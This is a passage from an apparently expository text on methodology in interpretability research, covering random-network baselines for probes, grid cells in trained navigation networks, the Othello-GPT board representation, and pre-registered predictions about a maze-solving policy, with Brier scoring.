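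A baseline can also behave unexpectedly. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether a probe could locate a change that the researchers had made to a model's activations. When they had changed nothing, the probe still picked the designated place in 77 of 540 cases, more often than chance would predict (p = 0.014), and they could not find out why. Some of the probe's later scores were above chance, but the researchers did not count them as evidence because they were no better than this baseline and lower than the scores for random networks.

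### When an untrained network does as well

If an untrained network scores as well as a trained one, training wasn't needed for that score. The trained network may still contain the mechanism the researchers were looking for. The film review result, for instance, does not show that BERT cannot represent whether a review is positive.

Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with a random network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe predicted parts of speech about equally well from both, with 96.6% accuracy for ELMo and 96.3% for the random network. On the control task, however, it scored about 65% on ELMo and 76% on the random network. Word identity was harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so the probe probably relied more on something ELMo had learned about parts of speech. This argument depends on control tasks, which have the weaknesses described above. But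 Hewitt and Liang also cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained networks clearly beat untrained ones when the probe had fewer training examples.

The input alone can give a high score, which leaves a trained network little room to do better. In the product review example, suppose the trained network has a 0.9 probability of scoring about the same as untrained networks if it has no representation of sentiment, and a 0.6 probability if it has one. Scoring about the same then favours there being no representation by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

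A better test uses sentences whose labels depend on more than which words they contain. The researcher could write pairs such as "The new phone is worse than the old one" and "The old phone is worse than the new one", and train the probe to predict whether the new phone is the worse one. If the untrained networks average 54% and the trained one reaches 81%, the network has learned something that the first test could not detect. The dead salmon paper likewise suggests a task that a linear probe cannot solve from the tokens alone.

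Beating an untrained network is not strong evidence for a particular mechanism, because training also teaches word associations, the rival explanation that static embeddings are used to test. The dead salmon paper repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for places on a small Pythia model. The input vectors alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The paper takes this as confirmation that the model learns to encode space explicitly. But those standard deviations measure how much the random networks differ from each other, so a modest gain can amount to many standard deviations if the random networks all score nearly the same. The result shows that the trained layers make location easier to decode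 than random layers do, which might only mean that they sort places into countries more accurately.

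## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Even when training clearly produces a pattern, the task may not be the reason. Neuroscientists trained networks to keep track of their own position, and some units came to resemble grid cells, a type of neuron in the brains of rats and other mammals. This suggested that brains have grid cells because navigation requires them. Another group later trained more than 11,000 such networks. Only about a tenth of those that learned the task had grid-like units, and whether these units appeared depended largely on how the network's output encoded its position.

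### Grid cells in brains and in networks

As a rat walks around a room, a grid cell fires at many spots, which form a lattice of triangles across the floor. Each spot has six nearest neighbours, so researchers call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells belong to groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same spacing between spots. This spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Grid cells send signals to the hippocampus, where place cells each fire at one or a few spots.

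Many neuroscientists think grid cells serve path integration, working out where you are by adding up your own movements. This is hard to test in animals because experimenters struggle to disturb grid cells without also disturbing neighbouring cells. Training a network on path integration offered another way to test the idea.

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 connected units, each holding one number. At every time step the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction, and it learned to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Cueva and Wei mapped each unit's average activity across the arena. "Surprisingly", they write, some maps looked like grids, although nothing in the input repeated at regular intervals. Other units responded near walls, as the brain's border cells do. These units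 appeared earlier in training than the grid-like ones, an order that roughly matched studies of young rats. Cueva and Wei called the overall agreement between the network and the brain "strong evidence" that the part of the brain containing such cells may efficiently encode position from velocity.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". The word "generic" matters because if nearly any network that learns the task develops grid cells, the task is a good explanation for why brains have them. The explanation may instead lie in the designs if only a few of them produce grid cells.

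Cueva and Wei's own paper contained some evidence for the second possibility. Grids appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise and a penalty on the units' activity, meant to represent the energy that neurons use. The grids were square in a square arena, whereas rats' grids are hexagonal even in square rooms. They also mention that Ingmar Kanitscheider and Ila Fiete had trained a network on navigation tasks in 2016 and reported no grid-like patterns.

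### More than 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how likely a network trained on path integration is to have grid cells. They varied the type of network, the function each unit applies to its input, what the network had to output, the training algorithm, the random seed and several other settings. They counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 metres wide.

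The study detected grids with a standard grid score, which compares a unit's map with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150, so the score is high when a map matches much better at the first two angles than at the other three. The study counted a network as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above 0.8.

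Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, and about 10% of those had a grid-like unit, according to *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), a news article from Fiete's institute, the McGovern Institute. The 10% figure is probably too high, because a network needed only one such unit to count, some high-scoring units had triangular symmetry without a repeating pattern, and the researchers focused on settings close to those already known to produce grids.

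The output made the largest difference:

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | did not appear |
| distance and angle from a fixed point | did not appear |
| many "place cells", each with a bump of activity around its own spot | did not appear |
| the same, with a trough around each bump (difference of Gaussians) | rarely, for a narrow range of settings |
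| a particular version of bump and trough (difference of softmaxes) | often, but depending on width and seed |

The first row does not refute Cueva and Wei's result. They also used x and y outputs, but Schaeffer and colleagues do not list the added noise or the penalty on activity among the settings they varied.

Even the networks that developed grid cells differed from brains. They almost always had a single module, and its spacing depended on the width the researchers had chosen for the bumps. Real place cells have firing fields of varying widths, and many fire at several spots. When the researchers gave the output cells these properties, the networks still tracked position accurately but had no grid cells.

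They also found that a series of earlier papers described the output as a bump and a trough of equal height, but the code used the difference of softmaxes. Networks trained to produce the output as described did not form grids.

### Why a trough produces a lattice

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation for the dependence on the output in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), three years before the large sweep. Their explanation resembles the derivation that puts the months on a circle.

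Let *P* be a table with a row for each position in the arena and a column for each output cell, and let *g* be the list of one hidden unit's activity at every position. The theory assumes that training finds the *g* that minimises

‖P − ggᵀP‖² + penalty(g), with gᵀg = 1

The first term is the error when *g* alone has to reproduce the outputs, and the penalty discourages negative activity. Without the penalty, the best *g* is the leading eigenvector of PPᵀ, a matrix whose entries measure how similar the required outputs are at each pair of positions. If that similarity depends only on the distance and direction between the positions, the eigenvectors are waves across the floor, similar to the waves found for the months.

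The eigenvalue of each wave measures how strongly its frequency is present in the shape of the output. For a bump of width *s*, it is proportional to exp(−s²k²), where *k* is the frequency. This is largest at *k* = 0, which is no wave at all, so a plain bump favours flat activity. Now subtract a wider bump, of width *t* and equal volume, to make a trough. The eigenvalue becomes proportional to

(exp(−s²k²/2) − exp(−t²k²/2))²

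which is zero at *k* = 0 and peaks at

k² = 2 ln(t²/s²) / (t² − s²)

With bump widths of 12 and 24 cm, *k* is 0.080 per centimetre, a wavelength of about 78 cm. Waves of this length are favoured equally in all directions. The penalty on negative activity then favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice with a spacing of about 91 cm. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. If the two bumps have equal height instead of equal volume, the wider one dominates and flat activity is favoured again, which explains why the output described in the earlier papers failed.

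This derivation does not use velocity. In a fuller version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of network, one of which received place cell activity directly and did no path integration. All three formed square grids when the bumps were broad, irregular patterns when the bumps had troughs, and hexagonal grids when activity also had to be non-negative. As Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge, grid cells therefore do not imply path integration.

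They also compared Banino's most grid-like units with smoothed random noise, a simple null model, and found that the units' grid scores were no higher. Smoothed noise would therefore also have passed the test used in the best-known report of hexagonal grids emerging from navigation.

### The reply and the answer to it

In November 2022, Sorscher and five colleagues replied to the sweep with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. According to their critics in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), they argued that the theory already covered the failures and that the sweep wrongly implied hidden fine-tuning. They also showed that grids persisted when bump width varied between 11 and 13 cm, and released new code that produced lattices from plain bumps.

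Schaeffer and colleagues answered that they had no objection to tuning as such. They objected to choosing outputs that produce grids and then presenting the grids as a result of navigation. They also ran new tests:

- *Plain bumps.* The new code used a more complicated network, and its lattices were square. They disappeared when the researchers reduced dropout (randomly silencing units during training), lowered the learning rate or changed the training algorithm. The network still tracked position in each case.
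- *Bump width.* The original sweep had covered widths from 8 to 20 cm. Repeating it with networks as large as those in the reply again showed that small changes could remove the grids.
- *Non-negative activity.* According to the theory, this should favour hexagonal over square lattices. It raised the hexagonal scores but raised the square scores more.

The original sweep also tested the theory's range of suitable troughs. No lattices formed outside that range, as predicted, but most networks inside it also failed to form them, although the theory predicted they would. In a dense search within the range, one run out of 1,086 did at least as well as the difference of softmaxes, and two runs that differed from it only in the random seed did poorly. The theory therefore seems to give a necessary but not sufficient condition for grids in these networks.

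Both sides agree that the output matters but disagree about whether troughs are a fair assumption. Sorscher and colleagues call their constraints simple and biologically plausible, and interpret the trough as grid cells inhibiting place cells whose spots are near the animal's position. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that recorded place cells have no trough. They also complain, correctly, that the 2023 paper leaves the trough out of its highlights and summary, although a short description on its first page calls "center-surround outputs" essential.

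A separate argument for the trained networks is that they predict recordings from rodents' brains almost as well as another animal's recordings do. But Sorscher and colleagues found that random maps with the same averages and correlations as the real maps predicted the recordings about equally well. Even a model that does not navigate was therefore likely to predict them this well.

### Spatial cells without navigation

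Luo, Mok and Love looked for spatial cells in networks that had never learned to navigate. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, they moved a simulated animal around a virtual room and fed what it saw to object-recognition networks. Linear probes decoded the animal's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall, even when the networks had random weights. Many units met the usual criteria for place cells, border cells or head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a certain way. Removing the most spatial units hurt decoding no more than removing units at random.

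The study sets a useful minimum standard for claims about those three cell types, but it did not directly test grid cells, which, as a reviewer pointed out, do not appear in the analyses. Reviewers also objected that rats' spatial cells keep working in the dark, and that showing a null model exists is not enough without checking whether real cells do better. The researchers answered that they had offered a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. Their two decoding baselines were weak because both ignored the images. A probe on the raw pixels would have shown how much the networks contributed.

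When an animal moves by one lattice spacing, all the grid cells in a module return to the same pattern of activity, so the module's possible patterns form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports such a torus in ten-day-old rats, before their eyes and ears open and before they explore. The structure therefore can't first arise from an individual rat's practice at navigation. Evolution could still have favoured it because it helps with navigation, and Sorscher and colleagues say they do not intend training as a model of development.

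The torus also illustrates a successful prediction. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, hand-built models of grid cells implied that the relationships between cells would stay the same across environments and during sleep, and later experiments confirmed this. Fiete co-wrote one of those models. The trained networks, by contrast, mostly reproduced what neuroscientists already knew. As the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris told the McGovern Institute, networks have so many parameters that "getting them to replicate an existing result is not as surprising".

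More recent models often add an explicit requirement. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) requires equal steps across the floor, in any direction, to change the network's activity by equal amounts, and reports that this is crucial for hexagonal grids. But *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) still makes the broader claim in its introduction that networks trained on path integration develop grid-like patterns, and it calls the existing accounts of grid and place cells "well-established".

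### The share of networks to expect

Before training any networks, researchers could have written down the share of reasonable designs in which they expected grid units to appear. Suppose one researcher thinks the task alone produces grid cells and expects them in 80% of the networks that learn it. Another thinks they come from particular design choices and expects them in 10%. Both numbers are invented, and the 10% is chosen to match what the sweep later found.

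If researchers fix one design in advance and it produces grid units, the result favours the task by 0.8 to 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 8. But suppose they try up to 20 different designs and report the first that works. Under the rival hypothesis, treating the designs as independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

Under the task hypothesis it is almost exactly 1, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.14. The published network and its maps would look the same in both cases. Researchers who already know what grid cells look like and adjust the design towards them may need far fewer than 20 attempts. This can happen without dishonesty, because each adjustment can seem like an ordinary improvement to the model.

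Including the networks without grid units reverses the conclusion. If 2 of 20 independently chosen networks that learned the task have grid units, the result favours the rival hypothesis over the task hypothesis by about nine billion to one. The sweep found a similar share among thousands of networks. These were not an independent sample of all reasonable designs, but they were chosen in a way that favoured grid units, which makes the low share harder for the task hypothesis to explain.

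The expectation would also have to specify which network designs count as reasonable. Someone who accepts only non-negative networks whose outputs have well-chosen troughs would find grid units much more often, and the 80% might look about right. The claim would then be as much about those outputs as about navigation. To show that navigation adds something, researchers would need to compare these networks with ones that have the same outputs but do no path integration, and Sorscher and colleagues found hexagonal grids in those too.

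A more cautious researcher might have predicted only that path integration sometimes leads to grid cells, in perhaps 5 to 20% of networks, and the sweep would have confirmed that. But if about nine in ten networks that learn to track their position do so without grid cells, the need to track position does not explain why brains have them.

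## The board inside an Othello-playing network: rival hypotheses put to the test

Researchers who trained networks to navigate already knew what a grid cell looks like. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, also knew they were looking for a game board inside a network that had seen only lists of moves. They found one, but in a form that conflicted with a common assumption about how networks store information. Five months later, another researcher resolved the conflict by relabelling the pieces, an idea he had written in his notes before testing it.

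### A network that sees only moves

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times. Working out the board position from a list of moves therefore takes some calculation.

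Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. It has eight layers, and each activation has 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for every square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when the game starts. The network receives neither the rules nor the board. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on games drawn from about 140,000 played in human championships.

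On new games, the first version's preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. It still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

That result rules out memorised games, but not what Li and colleagues call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves. Legal moves can be poor evidence that a network represents the board. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an extreme example in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes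 a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### Two kinds of probe

Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong on 47% of squares. The table gives the lowest error each kind of probe reached at any layer of the network. The nonlinear probe has one more layer than the linear probe, like the probe that Hewitt and Liang found to be very good at memorising.

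| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe was little more accurate on trained networks than on the untrained one. Discs occupied 47% of squares, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on 23.5% of squares. The linear probes had about that error rate, so they could probably distinguish occupied squares from empty ones but mostly could not distinguish the two players' discs.

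The nonlinear probe recovered the colours, but it might have computed them itself from traces of the moves. On the untrained network, which serves as a control, the same probe was wrong on at least a quarter of the squares, so training had evidently made the board much easier to recover.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations at five consecutive layers, in small steps, until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On a second set of boards, which no legal game could produce, it reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned correlations from games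 that reach those boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses something like a board to choose its moves.

### Why a nonlinear board was a problem

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appears "nonlinear in an essential way". This challenged the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store each feature as a direction in their activations. Much of interpretability relies on such directions, including linear probes, sparse autoencoders and the steering experiments with pain and bliss. If networks could store and use important features in some other form, these methods might miss them.

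In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described two readings of the evidence. The network might have a nonlinear representation that it could use directly, or it might store simpler features as directions, from which the nonlinear probe calculated the disc colours. Nanda had expected the second, because a network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which can easily read any combination of directions. But he considered the successful interventions moderate evidence for the first. He gave no probabilities, and he wrote this account of his expectations after he had the result.

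The simpler features turned out to be "mine" and "theirs", which mark whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The network predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each once the colours are swapped. With these features, the network can apply one rule to both players.

A linear probe for black and white must fail on such a network, even if the network also records whose turn it is. Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc is black when *t* and *m* have the same sign. A linear probe can only calculate a score of the form

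score = at + bm + c

The two scores for a black disc, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c, and so do the two scores for a white disc, a − b + c and −a + b + c. So no threshold can have both black scores above it and both white scores below it. A nonlinear probe can combine *t* and *m* to get the colour, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probe did this.

### What Nanda wrote down before the test

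Nanda's post says he began without a definite hypothesis. He swapped parts of the activations between two games that differed only in their last move, and found that one neuron in the sixth of the eight layers had a large effect. To find out what it responded to, he took the 30 positions, out of 3,000 from 50 games, on which it was most active, and averaged their boards in three ways: by whether each square was occupied, by colour, and by colour with black and white swapped on every other move. The third average showed a clear pattern: one square always held an opponent's disc, and the next square on the diagonal always held the player's own. A few other neurons also made sense only with the colours swapped.

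He then wrote in his notes that linear probes might fail because the game is turn-based, and that the internal representations "don't actually care about white or black". He trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move, instead of checking more neurons. Black is always the player to move in the first set and always the opponent in the second, so the problem with signs disappears within each set. If the idea was right, both probes should work.

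Both probes were nearly perfect. The probe trained on black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns once Nanda swapped its answers, and the two probes' directions were almost exact opposites. He then reversed the activation's coordinate along one of these directions, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

The note counts as a prediction because it came before the probe results, and the probes could have contradicted it. The neurons that suggested the idea and the probes that tested it were different kinds of evidence, although both came from the same network. But the note included no probability and no score that would count as failure, and readers learned of it only after the test had succeeded. Nanda also left out the first and last five moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' version. The labels "mine" and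 "theirs" came later still. Nanda had been thinking of the "next" and "previous" player, and credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with the cleaner description.

Olah may have made the clearest prediction. Nanda reports hearing afterwards that Olah had discussed the question with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors. Olah had "pre-registered" the view that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Nanda doesn't say when Olah made the prediction, how he worded it or how confident he was. Still, the disagreement between two well-informed researchers is better evidence that the result was in doubt than Nanda's recollection that it "could have gone either way".

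### A larger test

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then did a fuller study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained a single linear probe for all turns, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". At its best layer, the probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. With black and white as labels instead of "mine" and "yours", linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%.

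The study's untrained baseline is less convincing. A linear probe on a random network scored only 34 to 37%, while guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game would score 61.8%. A probe should at least learn to guess "empty", so something besides the lack of training probably lowered its score. Li and colleagues' untrained network had scored over 70% with the black and white labels. The study therefore doesn't establish how much of the 99.6% accuracy required training.

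The interventions don't depend on that baseline. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' much more complicated method and 2.72 with no intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors.

They usually had to edit several layers to change the predictions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that editing the linear board affected the next move only at layers around the middle of the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which several layers write the board while others are already using it. If so, a later layer can overwrite a change made at only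 one layer.

Nanda and colleagues also stated their expectation that, if the network used the board to find legal moves, the correct board would appear in earlier layers than the correct moves. But from about the middle of the game onwards, the moves often came first, "to our surprise". The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game changed the moves, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without editing. The network seems to have more than one way of finding a legal move.

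### Which observations separated the hypotheses

No one published a table of rival expectations before these experiments. The table below is a reconstruction, so hindsight may have influenced it, although some of the entries follow from the algebra above.

| Observation | Move statistics, no board | Nonlinear board | Board as directions, "mine" and "theirs" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all moves are legal | possible | yes | yes | yes |
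| Linear probe finds black and white | no | no | no | no |
| Nonlinear probe finds them, far better than in an untrained network | unlikely | yes | yes | yes |
| Altering the board with the nonlinear probe changes the moves to match | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear probe finds "mine" and "theirs" | unlikely | unlikely | yes | yes |
| Adding one direction flips a disc | no | unlikely | yes | yes |

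All three hypotheses are consistent with the first two results. A network that stores "mine" and "theirs" as directions was bound to produce the second, which had seemed to count against linear representations. The third and fourth results count against the move-statistics hypothesis, but only the last two distinguish between the two kinds of board.

Some invented probabilities show how much depended on stating the linear hypothesis precisely. Suppose a reader gives the nonlinear and linear boards a probability of 0.5 each. If the linear hypothesis specifies "mine" and "theirs", the failure of the black and white probe has a probability of about 0.95 under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the reader's beliefs. But if the linear hypothesis is only that features are directions, the reader might expect black and white to be among them and give the failure a probability of only 0.3. The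 failure would then lower the probability of a linear board from 0.5 to 0.24. Li and colleagues' result was reasonable evidence against this vaguer version, the only one available at the time.

This may make the hypothesis impossible to refute, because if a probe fails, the hypothesis's defenders can always propose that the network stores some other feature. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron holding the square of the distance between two objects. Someone could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

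In the Othello case, rescuing the hypothesis by relabelling the squares was more than a change of words. The new labels follow from the rules of the game, and Nanda tried very few alternatives and settled on the idea before training the probe. The directions the probe found could also be used to control the network's moves, which a convenient relabelling wouldn't guarantee. If he had tried 50 ways of labelling the squares and reported the one that a linear probe could read, the evidence would have been much weaker.

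### A board built from many local rules

The table doesn't show how the network works out the board. A human would start with the opening position and update it after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because information passes through only eight layers and, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a game can last 60 moves. It has to work out the board at every point in the game with a few steps of parallel calculation.

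Researchers who traced individual neurons in 2024 concluded that the network probably uses a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron implements roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". (After the move, the turn passes to the opponent, so discs the mover has captured are now "theirs".) The rule ignores who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. It also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

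Other neurons use the board to predict legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by an opponent's disc and then one's own. In three of the later layers, neurons that each dealt with a single square recognised about 75% of these patterns almost without error. Switching off one of these neurons usually changed the probability of its move by only one or two percentage points, so each prediction must depend on many neurons. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a more general method.

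A general method and a collection of local rules would both produce a board that linear probes can read and researchers can edit, so the results in the table can't show which one the network uses. The evidence for local rules came from two other observations. One rule didn't carry over to other positions, and estimates of a square's state rose and fell from layer to layer, as they would if the network were combining many unreliable rules.

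Later work has kept both parts of this account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, sequences of yes-or-no questions, to describe what neurons respond to, but still describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to find legal moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) objects that using a separate direction for each square and state ignores that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and looks for structure the directions share. Such structure would make the board more than 64 unrelated facts, but the network could still fill it in using local rules.

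### Whether the network has a model of the game

If the network has a coherent model of Othello, it should allow the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues' compression test checks this. Their distinction test uses openings that lead to different boards, and checks whether the network identifies continuations that are legal on one board and illegal on the other. Both tests examine only the network's predictions, so they don't require choosing labels for a probe.

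The network trained on random games did well on both tests. The championship network did poorly on both, and when two openings led to the same board, it usually treated them as leading to different ones. This may be because human games contain information beyond the board. A beginner's opening may predict a different next move from an expert's, even if both reach the same position. But that can't easily explain what happened when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while the championship network failed immediately.

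Networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan showed a sharper contrast. One network almost always chose a legal next turn, and a linear probe on its activations found the current intersection 91% of the time, but it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the compression test. A probe can therefore decode a state from a network that still treats two routes to that state as different.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, which they consider prone to spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, although the error rose to between 3 and 6% when a model had to produce two moves in a row. They then looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the average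 cosine similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 across the pairs they tested. In the examples they plotted, each square's vector was most similar to that of a neighbouring square. They call their results "considerably stronger evidence" for a world model than the earlier work.

That seems wrong, because the rival hypothesis predicts much the same results. Models trained on the same games would learn similar move statistics, and their activations could match for that reason. Neighbouring squares could also have similar vectors because players often use them at similar points in a game, much as neighbouring months have similar vectors because they occur near the same words. Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the board's grid even in the weights of probes trained on an untrained network. Yuan and Søgaard also compared versions of the models trained on only 20,000 games, which still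 made illegal moves 24 to 38% of the time on random games. Activations can therefore match closely even when the models often get the rules wrong. The comparison included no untrained models, so it doesn't show how much similarity to expect without learning.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that recent work has converged on a modest definition, an internal representation from which you can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT meets this definition whether it computes the board by a general method or by hundreds of local rules. *MetaOthello* makes the task harder by training on several versions of the game, so the same sequence of moves leads to different boards under different rules.

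*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, proposes a more demanding test. The researcher trains the network further on small artificial datasets that are consistent with the supposed world model, then examines how it generalizes to new cases. A network that has learned the board should tend to give the same answer for any two openings that reach the same position. This tests whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new, which neither a probe nor a list of legal moves can establish.

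A prediction that a network "will have a world model" therefore needs to specify the test, because the result can depend on it. A nonlinear probe could recover over 90% of the board squares from the championship network, but the network failed when an unexpected legal move led to a position unlike those in the games it had learned.

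## Findings that others were asked to predict first: a maze-solving network and emergent misalignment

Nanda did not share his note about Othello until the test had succeeded, and Olah's prediction is known only through Nanda, who heard about it later. Two other teams asked outsiders what they expected before publishing a result. The team studying the maze-solving network posted a questionnaire online and collected probabilities that anyone can still score. The team studying emergent misalignment, which became one of the best-known surprises in AI safety, surveyed researchers, but its public accounts of the survey include no numbers.

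### A mouse, some cheese and a list of questions

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. The mouse always started in the bottom-left corner, and during training the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so going to the top-right corner earned about as much reward as going to the cheese. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

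In early 2023 the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which invited readers to predict what his team had found inside this network. The team favoured shard theory, which holds that training gives a network several separate drives, or shards, each strongest in situations like those in which it earned reward. Team members had recorded their own predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias and to learn which results they could foresee and which surprised them. Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, and asked readers not to treat the announcement as a sign of success.

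Some questions called for a description of how the mouse would behave, but most called for a probability. These covered whether the team could halve the mouse's success at finding cheese by editing activations, without making it much worse at reaching the corner; whether a linear probe halfway through the network would recover the cheese's position; and whether the network had one goal, several goals that depend on context, or "something else weirder". An appendix listed eleven statements about how distances in the maze affect the mouse's choice.

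A few readers posted probabilities. One had already chatted with the team about its results, and another had been studying a network trained on a related game. Another commenter asked whether the team had also written down what it would expect if a given assumption were false, noting that otherwise people can explain away a wrong prediction and keep their favorite assumptions. The questionnaire asked for only one probability per outcome, so readers can't tell which theory an answer came from.

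### Matching the questions to the results

The team reported its findings in a March 2023 blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. An October paper of the same name (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) added more careful measurements. Together, the post and paper answer some of the questions.

| Question | Probabilities given | Published result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
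| Does the network combine at least a cheese-seeking and a corner-seeking policy? | 60, 60, 65, 70, 85% | It can pursue both objectives | Yes |
| Does the network store some influences on its decisions in an obviously readable way? | 50, 65, 90, 90% | Some activations mark the cheese's position, and moving the mark moves the mouse | Yes |
| Can an edit halve cheese-finding and largely spare corner-finding? | 85, 90, 92% | After one edit the mouse ignores the cheese "most of the time" | Probably |
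| Can editing 0.01% of activations steer the mouse to a range of places in 75% of mazes? | 1, 10, 15, 35, 40% | Editing one activation in 32,768 works for some places, with no count of mazes | Unclear |
| Can a linear probe locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy? | 60, 60, 60, 70, 80, 80% | The March post left this for later | Unknown |

In mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 70% of the time. This might have surprised several respondents, who had said the mouse would mostly go to the corner unless the cheese was close. But the questionnaire didn't ask how often it would reach the cheese, so they gave no number to compare with the result.

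The Brier score measures how good such probabilities were. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability given to "yes", and *o* is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The score rewards honesty. If someone believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*, they should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

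which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

The five respondents score 0.16, 0.16, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.02 on the first question in the table, an average of 0.11. The average on the second question is 0.10, even though the example given in that question, "a positive activation representing where the agent is 'trying' to go", nearly describes the team's main result. Anyone who based their answer on the example would have scored well.

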